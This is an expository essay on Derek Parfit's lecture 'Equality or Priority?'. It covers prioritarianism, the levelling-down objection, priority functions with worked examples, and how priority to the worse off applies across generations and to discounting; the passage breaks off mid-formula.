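# Derek Parfit's "Equality or Priority?" and priority to the worse off across generations

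## What Parfit's lecture asks and the views it distinguishes

"Equality or Priority?" is a lecture by the British philosopher Derek Parfit about how benefits and burdens should fall on different people. Many people think it can be right to accept a smaller total of benefits so that those who have least get more. Parfit argued that this judgement can rest on either of two beliefs, which philosophers had often confused. One is that inequality is bad in itself. The other is that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, which involves no objection to inequality as such. The two beliefs usually lead to the same choices, but only the first implies that removing inequality is in one way good even when this harms some people and benefits no one. Parfit called the case against this implication the levelling-down objection.

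The view that the worse off should have priority is now called prioritarianism. Philosophers and economists have applied it to taxation, health care and climate policy, and it bears on how much people alive today should give up for people born long after them.

Parfit gave the lecture at the University of Kansas on 21 November 1991, and the university's philosophy department published it as a pamphlet, *Equality or Priority?* (1995). A much shorter version, *Equality and Priority* (1997), appeared in the journal *Ratio*. The collection *The Ideal of Equality* (2000) reprinted the full text with light revisions. The shorter version omits two passages that matter here, on whole lives and on the diminishing importance of well-being.

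Parfit's 1991 lecture set off the philosophical debate about the priority view, but the idea was older. Thomas Nagel's essay "Equality" (1979) comes close to it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) also lists Larry Temkin and Paul Weirich in 1983 and Dennis McKerlie in 1984 as forerunners. McKerlie's *Equality and Priority* (1994) took the name "priority view" from an unpublished manuscript of Parfit's. Adler and Norheim's *Prioritarianism in Practice* (2022) points out that welfare economists had been using the same idea, without the name, since the 1970s.

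### Nagel's two children

Parfit took his opening example from Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel stipulated that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would gain from the city. He still thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, though not so urgent that nothing could outweigh it. Parfit put figures on the case:

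| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

The figures stand for levels of well-being, meaning how well each child's life goes. Each extra unit is an equal benefit to whoever gets it, so someone who rises from 9 to 10 gains as much as someone who rises from 99 to 100. The units therefore cannot be sums of money, because the same sum usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. They need not measure only happiness, since Parfit allowed that better health, a longer life or education might count. He needed a scale on which one benefit could be smaller than another, because Nagel's case is a test only if the worse-off child gets the smaller benefit.

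Parfit also assumed that no one in his examples deserves to be better off than anyone else, or has a special claim to the goods in question. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick had objected that most goods already belong to particular people, so they are not available for anyone to distribute. Parfit set this objection aside, arguing that some cases involve no such claims and that these cases give the subject enough to study. He compared only outcomes in which the same people exist, a restriction that matters when a choice affects who is born.

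A person can be worse off at a particular time without being worse off over a lifetime. Someone who is badly off today may have a better life overall than a neighbour who is now comfortable. Nagel and John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) dominated the debate about distribution, both compared whole lives. Parfit did not argue for this. He assumed that the people in his examples who are worse off at the time are also worse off over their lives, and in a note he mentioned his earlier argument, from the nature of personal identity, for comparing people at particular times instead. Later work has mostly settled on lifetimes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes lifetime well-being in its definition.

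Parfit distinguished being worse off from having an urgent need. Suppose one programme would slightly relieve a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich, while another would pay for seaside holidays for the same number of poor people. Suppose also that everyone involved would prefer the holiday to so little relief. Anyone who still gives priority to relieving the pain is favouring a smaller benefit to people whose lives go better. Parfit did not think this absurd, but it differs from the view he wanted to examine, and he did not pursue it.

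### Equality, utility and priority

Utilitarians hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. In Nagel's case they choose the suburb, because its total is 34 rather than 30. It makes no difference to them that the extra units go to the child who already has more.

Telic egalitarians (from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal) hold that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. Like utilitarians, they may also object to inequality because it breeds envy or gives some people power over others, but unlike utilitarians, they think it is bad even when it has no such effects. Parfit thought their view naturally applied to everyone who ever lives, so that it is bad if Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are now.

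Hardly anyone could care about equality alone. A pure egalitarian would see nothing to choose between a community in which everyone flourishes and one in which everyone is equally wretched. The plausible version is pluralist: it is better if there is more equality, and also better if people are better off, and the two have to be weighed against each other. Parfit illustrated the weighing with three outcomes:

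- everyone is at 150;
- half the people are at 199 and half at 200;
- half are at 101 and half at 200.

Pure egalitarians rank the equal outcome best, and utilitarians rank it worst because its average well-being is 150, compared with 199.5 and 150.5 in the others. Most pluralists would rank it between the other two. They would give up perfect equality for the large gain in the outcome with half at 199 and half at 200, but not for a half-unit gain in the average with a gap of 99 between the halves. For cases between these clear ones, they can rely only on their judgement. Parfit thought it hard to say how low the worse-off half could fall, with the other half at 200, before it would be better for everyone to be at 150.

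Deontic egalitarians also think that people should sometimes aim for equality, but for reasons other than making the outcome better, usually justice or fairness in how people treat each other. Telic and deontic egalitarians can disagree when nobody is responsible for an inequality. Parfit imagined people who are about to share some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters the goods unequally. A telic egalitarian has a reason to collect them and start again, but a deontic egalitarian may not, because nobody has acted unfairly. Some deontic views give equal shares only to those who cooperate in producing the goods. Parfit observed that under these views future generations would have no claims at all.

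Parfit tests these views with the Divided World, in which two halves of humanity do not know that the other exists, perhaps because no one has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one state, half the people are at 100 and half at 200. In the other, everyone is at 140. Many people would judge the equal state better, although its average is 10 units lower. Telic egalitarians can explain that judgement by saying that inequality is bad in itself, but deontic egalitarians cannot explain it, since neither half has wronged the other.

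Parfit then offered another explanation, which does not appeal to equality. He called it the Priority View: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." On this view, the gain to the people at 100 counts for more, unit for unit, than the loss to the people at 200, and that may be enough to make the equal state better. Parfit compared this to the way people high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and would find it just as hard if no one were lower down. Similarly, a benefit to someone at level 9 matters as much as it does because that person is at 9, and it would matter just as much if everyone else were at 9 too, or if there were no one else.

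This can show which view a person holds. Nagel had called the move to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit asked whether it would be just as urgent to help the disabled child if there were no healthy sibling, and suspected that Nagel would say yes. If so, Nagel was using the language of equality to express a belief about priority.

### Two kinds of diminishing returns

Utilitarians have their own argument for helping the poor, which is easy to mistake for the Priority View. They argue that resources have diminishing marginal utility, meaning that the more money people have, the less well-being they get from a little more. If a grant would raise a rich person's well-being by one unit and a poor person's by three, a utilitarian gives it to the poor person because that produces more well-being. If the grant would raise either person's well-being by exactly one unit, the utilitarian is indifferent,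 but the prioritarian still gives it to the poor person because, in Parfit's phrase, utility itself has "diminishing marginal moral importance".

The utilitarian argument also depends on facts that could be different. Parfit cited the economist Amartya Sen's point that some people with severe impairments may get less well-being than others from each unit of resources. A utilitarian must then direct resources to others, even though the people with impairments are worse off. The prioritarian claim is about how much a benefit of a given size matters, so it does not depend on how efficiently people turn resources into well-being. A large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a benefit to someone worse off, but the worse-off person's lower level of well-being always counts in their favour.

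### The formula, and how much priority

Later writers usually state the Priority View as a sum. If *w*₁ is one person's level of well-being, *w*₂ another's, and so on up to the last person *N*, the value of an outcome is

*g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ),

where *n* = *N* and *g*, the priority function, turns each person's well-being into moral value before the addition. The function must rise, so that more well-being is always better, and it must be strictly concave, which means that its curve flattens as it rises and each equal step up adds less than the one before. People whom a choice leaves at the same level add the same amount to both outcomes and drop out of the comparison. Economists call this property separability, and it is the formal counterpart of the altitude analogy.

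The formula is not in the lecture. Adler and Norheim list the assumptions needed to derive it from Parfit's claims, including that well-being is measurable and that any two outcomes can be compared. Parfit might well have objected, since he wrote in the 1997 version that, even in principle, there could not be precise differences between how well off different people are. The formula is therefore more precise than the view he held, though it is much easier to test.

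Parfit did not put Nagel's case through any such function. The sums below are an illustration, using his figures and a few simple curves:

| Priority function | City | Suburb | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* (utilitarian, no priority) | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| √*w* | 7.63 | 8.00 | Suburb |
| natural logarithm of *w* | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| −1/*w* | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City, narrowly |

The same people exist in both outcomes, so only the difference between the totals matters. The minus signs in the last row do not mean that the children's lives are bad.

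Moving to the suburb would give the healthy child five units, while moving to the city would give the disabled child one. The city is therefore the better choice only if the disabled child's unit, from 9 to 10, counts more than five times as much as the average unit between 20 and 25. It counts about 1.5 times as much with the square root, 2.4 times with the logarithm, and 5.6 times with −1/*w*. All three curves give priority to the worse off, but only the last favours the city, so someone could accept the Priority View and still move the family to the suburb. Parfit acknowledged that the view "does not tell us how much priority" to give, and that people must use their judgement.

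The Divided World is just as sensitive to the numbers chosen. In the 1997 and 2000 texts, Parfit raised the level of the equal state from 140 to 145. On the logarithmic function, the two states are equally good when that level is about 141.4, so the unequal state is better in the original version and worse in the revised one.

Choosing a curve steep enough to give the answer Nagel wanted also creates a problem for prioritarians. If two people are at level 10 and the curve is −1/*w*, lowering one of them to 5 reduces moral value by 0.1, while raising the other, however far, adds less than 0.1. No benefit to the second person could therefore outweigh the loss to the first. That is hard to reconcile with Parfit's statement in the 1997 version that sufficiently great benefits to the better off can outweigh benefits to the worse off. A prioritarian could keep the curve steep at low levels and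 make it flatten more slowly higher up, but would then need a reason for the change.

Nebel and Stefánsson, in *Calibration Dilemmas in the Ethics of Distribution*, show that the difficulty is general. Suppose that Ann is 0.9 units worse off than Bob, and that a prioritarian would rather bring Ann up to Bob's level than give Bob one more unit. This preference seems modest, since it gives up only a tenth of a unit in total. But if the prioritarian holds it whatever Bob's level is, each further unit of well-being must count for less than nine-tenths of the unit below it. All the units above any given level, however many there are, are then worth less than ten times the first of them. The eight units just below that level are worth more than thirteen times that same unit, because the values grow at the same rate on the way down. So if Ann were 8 units worse off than Bob, the prioritarian would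 have to bring her up to his level rather than give him any benefit, however large. Nebel and Stefánsson find this implausibly extreme, above all when Ann's life is already very good. The obvious way to avoid it is to favour Ann only when she and Bob are badly off. A prioritarian who uses the function −1/*w* does this, favouring Ann only while Bob is below 18, but the function still has the ceiling that made the loss from 10 to 5 impossible to outweigh.

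## Equality or priority: the levelling-down objection and the replies

The Priority View appealed to Parfit mainly because it avoids the levelling-down objection to telic egalitarianism. But Nebel and Stefánsson's result shows that it also has drawbacks.

### The objection

Suppose that half the people in the world are blind, and that someone blinds the rest. This benefits no one, but it removes the inequality, so a telic egalitarian has to say that the result is better in one way. Many people find this impossible to believe.

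Parfit contrasted this with a case in which the blind gain. After some genetic change, all children are born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons always transplant one of the sighted twin's eyes into the blind twin. Parfit was inclined to think this policy justified. People can welcome its results without caring about equality, because the policy is much better for everyone who would otherwise be blind. Levelling down benefits nobody, so equality is the only reason to favour it. Egalitarians who object only to unequal resources can avoid the example of the eyes, but they must still see something good in a natural disaster that destroys the extra wealth of the rich and helps nobody.

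The objection has to claim that blinding people for the sake of equality would be in no way good, not only that it would be wrong. Pluralist egalitarians already agree that it would be wrong, since they also care how well off people are, but they cannot accept that it would be in no way good. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, accepts the unwelcome implication that it would be good in one respect. He writes, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, because it is unfair, but he would not blind anyone.

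The economist S. Subramanian contends that levelling down is a difficulty only for pure egalitarians, who care about nothing but equality. That would be right if a moral theory could be wrong only in its final verdicts. Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replied that a theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better. A theory that counted red hair as a very small point in an outcome's favour would be mistaken even if this never changed a verdict.

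Egalitarians might also say that inequality is bad for the people who are worse off, so levelling down does benefit someone. Parfit thought this confused two questions. It is bad for me that I am less well off than a stranger, because I would gain from rising to their level, but it does not follow that I would gain if the stranger, whom I know nothing about, fell to mine.

### Strong and moderate egalitarians

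Pluralists disagree about how much inequality matters when nobody loses by it. The outcomes in this table are Parfit's, but the rule used in the last column is added here as an illustration. It takes the average and subtracts four-tenths of the gap between the two halves.

| Outcome | Average | Gap | Average minus 0.4 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Half at 100, half at 200 | 150 | 100 | 110 |
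| Half at 70, half at 200 | 135 | 130 | 83 |

Strong egalitarians think that inequality can make an outcome worse on balance even when it is worse for no one. They might therefore prefer an outcome with everyone at 100 to one with half at 100 and half at 200. Moderate egalitarians think the benefits always outweigh the inequality in such cases, so they prefer the second outcome but still regret its inequality.

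Critics had dismissed the moderate view as trivial because equality never seems to make a difference. Parfit answered that if nobody loses, inequality can grow a great deal only if the better off gain a great deal, so the benefits and the loss of equality rise roughly together. When the worse off lose, the two need not rise together. A moderate can consistently hold that half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than everyone at 100, although the better-off half gains more than three times what the other half loses.

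The illustrative rule gives these moderate verdicts, and would do so with any fraction of the gap between about 0.27 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the rule becomes strongly egalitarian, because raising the better-off half then makes the outcome worse. Shelly Kagan suggested a harder case, in which a very few people become much better off than everyone else. The total benefit is small, but the loss of equality is large if each person's complaint depends on how far they are below the best-off person. Parfit preferred measures that compare people with the average, or with everyone above them, and he thought the loss would be small on those measures.

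Moderates therefore avoid saying that levelling down could be better on balance. They still have to say that it is better in one way.

### Two ways out

Deontic egalitarians do not think inequality makes outcomes worse, so they have no reason to welcome its disappearance. They can say that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down to theirs.

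The Divided World, where the two halves of humanity are at 100 and 200 and have no contact, is a problem for deontic egalitarians. They cannot say that it would be better if everyone were at 140, nor can they appeal to envy or domination. Parfit thought it coherent but implausible to claim that inequality is bad in itself only between people who have some connection, since it would be a strange coincidence if inequality were intrinsically bad only where it could also have its usual bad effects.

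Telic egalitarians can prefer everyone at 140 to some people at 100 and others at 200, and so can prioritarians whose priority function is steep enough. The two views disagree when the people at 200 fall to 100. Telic egalitarians must see something good in that change, while prioritarians see nothing good in it because some people have lost well-being and no one has gained any. In Parfit's altitude analogy, climbers do not breathe more easily when those above them come down.

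### Does the objection depend on the person-affecting claim?

Temkin replies that the objection gets its force from a more general principle, the person-affecting claim. This holds that an outcome cannot be in any way worse if it is worse for no one, or in any way better if it is better for no one. If this is true, levelling down cannot be in any way good. Temkin argues that the claim is false.

His first counterexample is Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If they do not wait, they will be slightly better off, but their children will have worse lives. Most people think it would be better to wait. Yet children conceived years later would come from different eggs and sperm, so the children born now would never have existed if their parents had waited. If their lives are worth living,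 not waiting is not worse for them. It is also not worse for the children who would have been born later, because they never exist, and the parents gain from it. The person-affecting claim therefore implies that using up the resources is in no way worse.

A defender could make an exception for choices that affect who exists, so Temkin adds a case about desert. In one afterlife, saints fare better than sinners, as they deserve. In another, the saints are as well off as in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. The second seems worse in one way, though it is worse for nobody. John Broome replied that it is worse for the saints, because they suffer an injustice. Temkin then removes the saints, leaving only murderers who live as well as saints deserve to live. If that is bad, it is not because it is bad for the murderers. Broome sees no injustice there, because he thinks desert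 concerns only how people fare relative to others. Temkin thinks it also concerns how well they fare in absolute terms.

Parfit rejected retribution, but he still thought the analogy with it counted against the person-affecting claim. Suppose someone thinks the world would have been better if Hitler had secretly been made to suffer for his crimes. Parfit denied this because he thought that deserving to suffer seems to require a kind of free will that makes no sense. It would not have been enough to say that the suffering would have done Hitler no good. If that answer is inadequate against retribution, it is hard to see why it should work against equality.

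Temkin also reports an argument by Ingmar Persson that prioritarians cannot use the person-affecting claim. Raising one person from 10 to 11 benefits people as much as raising another from 50 to 51, yet prioritarians think the first improves the outcome more. So prioritarians, like egalitarians, hold that the goodness of an outcome depends on more than how much people benefit. Temkin concedes that prioritarians still avoid the levelling-down objection, because they never call a change better in any respect when it benefits no one. But Persson's argument means that they need some other explanation of what is wrong with levelling down.

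The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two answers from the philosopher Nils Holtug. He first argues that the objection needs no general principle. Suppose four people could be either at 3, 7, 10 and 15 or at 1, 1, 5 and 5. The gaps are smaller in the second outcome, so egalitarians seem bound to call it better in one respect, although everyone is worse off and the worst off have very little. Holtug thinks this shows directly that egalitarianism misdescribes what we care about. An egalitarian who measured inequality in proportion to the average could deny that the second outcome is more equal, but could not deny it if all four people fell to 1.

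Holtug's second answer replaces the person-affecting claim with a wider version. One outcome can be better than another in some respect only if it would be better for someone were it to come about, or the other would be worse for someone were that to come about instead. If the patient generation waits, their children will exist and have good lives. If existing can be better for a person than never existing, waiting is better for those children, so the wider claim allows it to be the better policy. The claim still rules out any good in levelling down. Holtug's first answer is safer, however, because Broome and others reject the assumption about existence, and the wider claim doesn't help with the case of the saints and sinners, who all exist in both afterlives.

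Parfit wrote in 1991 that the person-affecting claim has less force than the levelling-down objection and cannot strengthen it, and in 2012 he repeated that the objection does not assume the claim. In the lecture, he judged that the objection has "great force" but is not decisive. Temkin complains that, without the person-affecting claim, the objection is only an insistent denial of what egalitarians believe. The objection does rest on a judgement about particular cases, but so does the belief that it is unfair for some people to be blind while others can see.

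### One ranking, two explanations

Prioritarians and moderate egalitarians often agree about which outcome is better, and they can agree in every case. According to the decomposition theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, any prioritarian ranking of outcomes is the same as a ranking by total well-being minus some measure of inequality.

Under the same logarithmic priority function, an outcome with half the people at 100 and half at 200 is exactly as good as one with everyone at about 141.4. The average in the unequal outcome is 150, and an egalitarian can treat the difference, about 8.6 units per person, as the badness of the inequality. If the egalitarian does the same for every other outcome, ranking outcomes by the average minus this amount gives the same order as adding up the logarithms.

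Suppose the people at 200 fall to 100. In the egalitarian's account, the average drops by 50 and the badness of inequality drops from 8.6 to zero, so the change is terrible overall but good in one respect. In the prioritarian's account, the sum of the logarithms falls and nothing improves. Although the two accounts rank every outcome the same way, the levelling-down objection applies only to the egalitarian's.

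The economist Marc Fleurbaey questioned whether the distinction between equality and priority matters outside philosophy in a paper subtitled "How Relevant Is the Distinction?", and Broome defended the distinction in one subtitled "A Useful Distinction". For an official who only has to rank policies, it makes no difference which explanation of a given ranking is correct. Every prioritarian ranking matches an egalitarian one, but many egalitarian rankings match no prioritarian one, because they let the well-being of people whom a choice does not affect change which outcome is better. Egalitarians who accept such rankings will sometimes make different choices from prioritarians, as well as giving different reasons.

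Subramanian concludes that the contrast between absolute and relative levels separates two types of egalitarian, rather than egalitarians from non-egalitarians. Parfit would not have minded counting prioritarians as egalitarians, since he suggested that they could be called "Non-Relational Egalitarians". The name does not settle whether levelling down is good in any way.

### One person at risk

The most influential recent attack on the Priority View concerns choices that affect only one person. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve made it in "Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Others" (2009), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version with figures. Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and doctors must treat her before they know which. Her levels of well-being would be:

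| | Severe impairment | Slight impairment | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for severe | 4 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Treat for slight | 2 | 10 | 6 |

With the square root as the priority function, the expected moral value is 2.32 if the doctors treat for the severe impairment and 2.29 if they treat for the slight one. A prioritarian who calculates this way chooses the treatment for the severe impairment, although the other treatment gives Anandi better prospects and nobody else is affected. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that the doctors could justify the other treatment to Anandi by appealing to her own interests.

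Otsuka and Voorhoeve contrast the case of one person facing a risk with that of two people whose futures are certain. Treatment would raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. Here there is good reason to favour Bernard, who is worse off, because Chimwala's gain would not compensate him. The prioritarian calculation treats the two cases alike, so Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that it ignores the difference between a risk that one person runs for her own benefit and a loss that one person bears for another's. Egalitarians can recognise this difference, since inequality requires at least two people.

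A prioritarian could avoid this problem by applying the priority function to each person's expected well-being. The second treatment then ranks higher, by 6 to 5.5. But suppose we could either give Carlie and Dave 50 each for certain or toss a coin to decide which of them gets 80 and which gets 20. Each person's expected well-being is 50 either way, so this method ranks the options equally, even though the toss is certain to produce an outcome that prioritarians consider worse. If the certain amount were even slightly below 50, the method would rank the toss higher.

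Andrew Williams proposed a different reply, which limits the Priority View to conflicts between people. On his view, the best option in a conflict is the one least unacceptable to the person with most reason to object to it. When only one person's interests are at stake, that person has a claim only to the highest expected well-being. Soto (2024), in *Three Kinds of Prioritarianism*, objects that egalitarians could use the same test. The test supports the Priority View only if people's absolute levels of well-being already determine what is unacceptable to them, which is what prioritarians need to show.

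Parfit still applied the Priority View to cases involving only one person, and denied that its verdict in them was mistaken. Suppose that Tom is equally likely to be at level 10 or at level 80. We must choose between raising him to 20 if he is at 10 and raising him to 91 if he is at 80, and we cannot ask him which he would prefer. The second option has the higher expected benefit, 5.5 units compared with 5. Parfit thought we should choose the first, because it is reasonable to be cautious when taking risks on someone else's behalf. If Tom could tell us that he preferred the second option, respect for his autonomy could justify choosing it.

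Parfit then added Ted, who is badly off if Tom is well off and well off if Tom is badly off. Otsuka agrees that we should now help whichever of them is badly off. But Tom's prospects are the same as when he was alone, and the gamble still offers him the higher expected benefit. Parfit asked why this should answer Tom's complaint when he is alone if it does not answer the same complaint when Ted is there. This is his best argument, though it does not fully meet the objection. Otsuka can reply that with Ted there, we would certainly be passing over someone badly off to benefit a different person who is better off. Parfit answered that if we should do something because it will certainly have a better effect, we should also do it when it has a one in two chance of that effect. But Otsuka and Voorhoeve deny that the effect is better in the same way when only one person is involved.

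Parfit also pointed out that egalitarians will often agree about Tom. If most people are at 50, raising him from 10 to 20 reduces inequality. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept this and say they object to the prioritarian explanation, which they test with cases that contain no inequality. Parfit offered such a case in reply. In one hell, fifteen people each suffer agony for a hundred years, and in another, a billion people each suffer it for one minute. The second contains slightly more suffering in total, but the first seems clearly worse. Neither contains any inequality, so Parfit claimed that only prioritarians could explain why the first is worse. The example is hard to reconcile with the end of the same article, where he says that his prioritarian principles do not apply when different people exist in different outcomes. The two hells cannot contain the same people, since one has fifteen inhabitants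 and the other a billion.

Parfit finally suggested giving some weight to people's prospects as well as to their final levels. Suppose that Jack will live to 70 unless we give him a treatment with equal chances of extending his life to 90 or shortening it to 60. The treatment raises his life expectancy to 75. Now suppose instead that Jack has a one in two chance of dying at 60 rather than 70, while Jill, who would also have lived to 70, has a one in two chance of living to 90. Jack's life expectancy is then 65 and Jill's is 80. If benefits matter more when they go to people with worse prospects, the second gamble is harder to justify than the first, which is what Otsuka and Voorhoeve believe. This makes the theory more complicated, because prospects then have to be weighed against outcomes.

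The dispute also depends on how we measure well-being. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, points out that Parfit took units of benefit for granted in the lecture and did not mention risk, whereas in his 2012 article he in effect assumes that one prospect is better for a person whenever its expected well-being is higher. On that assumption, the prioritarian doctors give Anandi the worse prospect. If the units come from another source, such as direct judgements about the size of benefits, an even chance of 4 or 7 might be better for her than an even chance of 2 or 10, and the doctors' choice would then be in her interests. But prioritarians who always answer this way face another difficulty. If the value of a gamble to each person follows the same curve as the priority function, their ranking is also the one a utilitarian would reach by measuring well-being through people's prospects.

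## Weighing people alive now against future people who will exist in any case

Parfit's cases mostly involve people living at the same time. The simplest way to extend them to later generations is to assume at first that the same people will exist whatever anyone does now. This is rarely true of real choices, because a policy large enough to change lives centuries from now also changes which children people conceive. But the assumption lets us compare people's levels of well-being before asking who should exist.

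### Whose level matters

Telic egalitarianism naturally covers everyone who ever lives, including the dead, such as the Inca peasants Parfit mentioned in the lecture. Nobody can help the dead now, so if their lives were worse than ours, any improvement in later lives widens the gap, and only a decline could narrow it. Moderate egalitarians will still welcome the improvement, but they have to regret it in one respect, so the levelling-down objection applies between people in different centuries as well as between contemporaries. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, use the Incas to illustrate how equality between generations can lead to counterintuitive verdicts.

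Deontic egalitarians can avoid this by limiting who owes what to whom. But if they give claims only to people who cooperate with one another, they also exclude future generations. Some philosophers reply that reciprocity can be indirect, with each generation repaying its predecessors by passing something on to the next. Schmidt and Barrett expect these ties between generations to weaken, and perhaps disappear, in the far future.

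Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, defends a deontic view that covers people in the distant future without treating them as our equals. He argues that people who will probably exist already have rights against us. If we spend money on trivial comforts instead of on limiting climate change that would badly affect people in two thousand years, Floris thinks we wrong those people, even if a generation living a century from now happens to solve the problem and no harm reaches them. But he holds that their rights are less stringent than those of living people, because actually being a person is a more valuable property than being expected to become one.

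Parfit thought the Priority View naturally had universal scope, regardless of such ties, because the urgency of a benefit depends only on the recipient's absolute level. He was discussing people in separate communities, but his reason applies equally to people in separate centuries. On this view, a benefit to someone at level 10 in the year 2300 matters as much as the same benefit to someone at level 10 today.

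### Ancient Egypt and the asteroid

Separability is the condition that people whom a choice does not affect make no difference to which outcome is better. Parfit gave the best-known argument for it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The argument is against average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. On that view, having a child is more likely to make things worse if the ancient Egyptians had very good lives, since the child is then more likely to lower the average. Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children".

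The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the argument to choices that leave the population unchanged. Its example uses a rule that multiplies the lowest level of well-being by three, the middle level by two and the highest by one, then adds the results. The choice affects two people, Able and Baker, but not the third, Rick, who could be an ancient Egyptian.

| | Able | Baker | Rick | Score |
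|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rick at 70, first option | 50 | 100 | 70 | 390 |
| Rick at 70, second option | 54 | 90 | 70 | 392 |
| Rick at 10, first option | 50 | 100 | 10 | 230 |
| Rick at 10, second option | 54 | 90 | 10 | 228 |

When Rick is at 70, Able is the worst off, so his four extra units count triple and outweigh Baker's loss of ten. When Rick is at 10, Able is in the middle, so his gain counts only double and Baker's loss outweighs it. We would therefore need to know how well Rick lived before choosing between Able and Baker. Prioritarians may disagree about the choice, since the first option scores higher under the square root and the logarithm, and the second scores higher under −1/*w*. But each function ranks the two options the same way whatever Rick's level.

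Temkin denies that this kind of dependence is a fault. He imagines space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet where it would benefit the inhabitants. In one case the inhabitants are much better off than people on all other planets, and in another they are much worse off. Their level of well-being and their gain are the same in both cases. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to make a larger sacrifice in the second case, whereas prioritarians must say that the benefit has the same value in both.

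The encyclopedia suggests that prioritarians could explain the difference by regret that, in the first case, the asteroid cannot go to a planet where people are worse off. This explains why the two cases feel different, but it does not justify a larger sacrifice in the second, so prioritarians have to reject that part of Temkin's judgement. Rejecting it seems easier when the groups live in different centuries rather than on different planets, because the judgement would then make the travellers' duty depend on how well people lived thousands of years ago.

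### Priority against numbers

On Parfit's Priority View, benefits matter more when they go to whichever generation is worse off. That is probably ours if living standards keep rising, but it will be our descendants' if war or climate damage makes them poorer than us.

Living people may be worse off than future people, but there may be far more future people. Schmidt and Barrett report an estimate by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill of 10¹⁴ expected future people if humanity stays on Earth, or about 10,000 for every person alive today. The illustrative table below gives the weight of a small benefit to someone at a wellbeing level of 40 relative to an equal benefit to someone at 80, then how many times better off future people would have to be for priority to the worse off to cancel a ratio of 10,000 to one.

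| Priority function | Weight at 40 relative to 80 | Times better off needed to cancel 10,000 to one |
|---|---|---|
| √*w* | 1.4 | 100 million |
| natural logarithm of *w* | 2 | 10,000 |
| −1/*w* | 4 | 100 |

So if future people are twice as well off as we are, even the steepest of these curves reduces their advantage in numbers only from 10,000 to 2,500.

The comparison assumes that we could help every future person as much as we could help a living one. Few policies come close to that. If we could help only three people at 80 for every one we could help at 40, −1/*w* favours helping the people at 40. Schmidt and Barrett also warn against relying on the exact population estimate. They report that the economist Tyler Cowen would mainly consider the next few thousand years, because he thinks humanity is unlikely to survive much longer than that.

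The ceiling on −1/*w* limits how much a benefit to one person can count, but not the combined weight of benefits to many people. No gain to one person at 80 could outweigh lowering someone else from 40 to 20, but gains to three people at 80 could if each rose above 240.

A view makes the number of people affected irrelevant only if it gives the worse off absolute priority. One such view, leximin, ranks outcomes by the level of the worst-off person and considers the next worst off only to break ties. The encyclopedia illustrates the drawback with the example of Darsh, who has tension headaches and the same serious chronic illness as a group of other people. A pill could either stop his headaches from becoming slightly worse or cure everyone else in the group of the illness. Under leximin, Darsh gets the pill even if it could cure thousands of others.

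Schmidt and Barrett note that giving overriding weight to the worst off might challenge longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is among the main moral priorities of our time. The challenge depends on future people being better off than we are. Even if they are better off on average, a population 10,000 times larger than ours could easily include someone with a worse life than anyone alive now, and leximin would then give that person absolute priority.

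### Discounting for growth

Economists already have a way to give less weight to benefits for richer generations. They commonly discount future consumption at a yearly rate of

pure time preference + *η* × growth.

Pure time preference means giving well-being less weight simply because it comes later. The second term reflects how an extra dollar does less for richer people. If *η* is 1, the well-being someone gets from an extra dollar falls by about 1 percent when their consumption rises by 1 percent. With growth of 2 percent and pure time preference of 1 percent, the discount rate is 3 percent, so a dollar of damage a century from now counts for about 5 cents today. Without pure time preference, it would count for about 14 cents.

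Over longer periods, pure time preference can give a destitute person's well-being far less weight than ours, which priority to the worse off cannot do. At 1 percent a year, the well-being of someone living about 926 years from now counts for one ten-thousandth as much as ours. In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen reports that moral philosophers broadly agree that the rate should be zero. He suspects that they have neglected agent-relative reasons, such as reasons to care more about people with whom we have closer ties. Parfit had objected that weaker ties do not justify discounting grave harms, and that a discount based on them would have to decline over time. Mogensen finds neither objection convincing.

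Cowen and Parfit (1992) argued against discounting well-being simply because it lies in the future. In *Caring about the Distant Future*, Cowen (2007) also rejects the argument that we should discount our successors' well-being because they will be richer. If extra wealth does less for the rich, he says, we can account for this with distributional weights, without a separate discount rate for time. Not everyone in a richer future will be rich, and discounting by date would give a poor person in 2150 less weight than an equally poor person today. Weights based on wealth would treat the two equally.

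Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, replaced pure time preference with priority. Under the functions they used, the discount rate becomes

*η* × growth in consumption + *γ* × growth in well-being,

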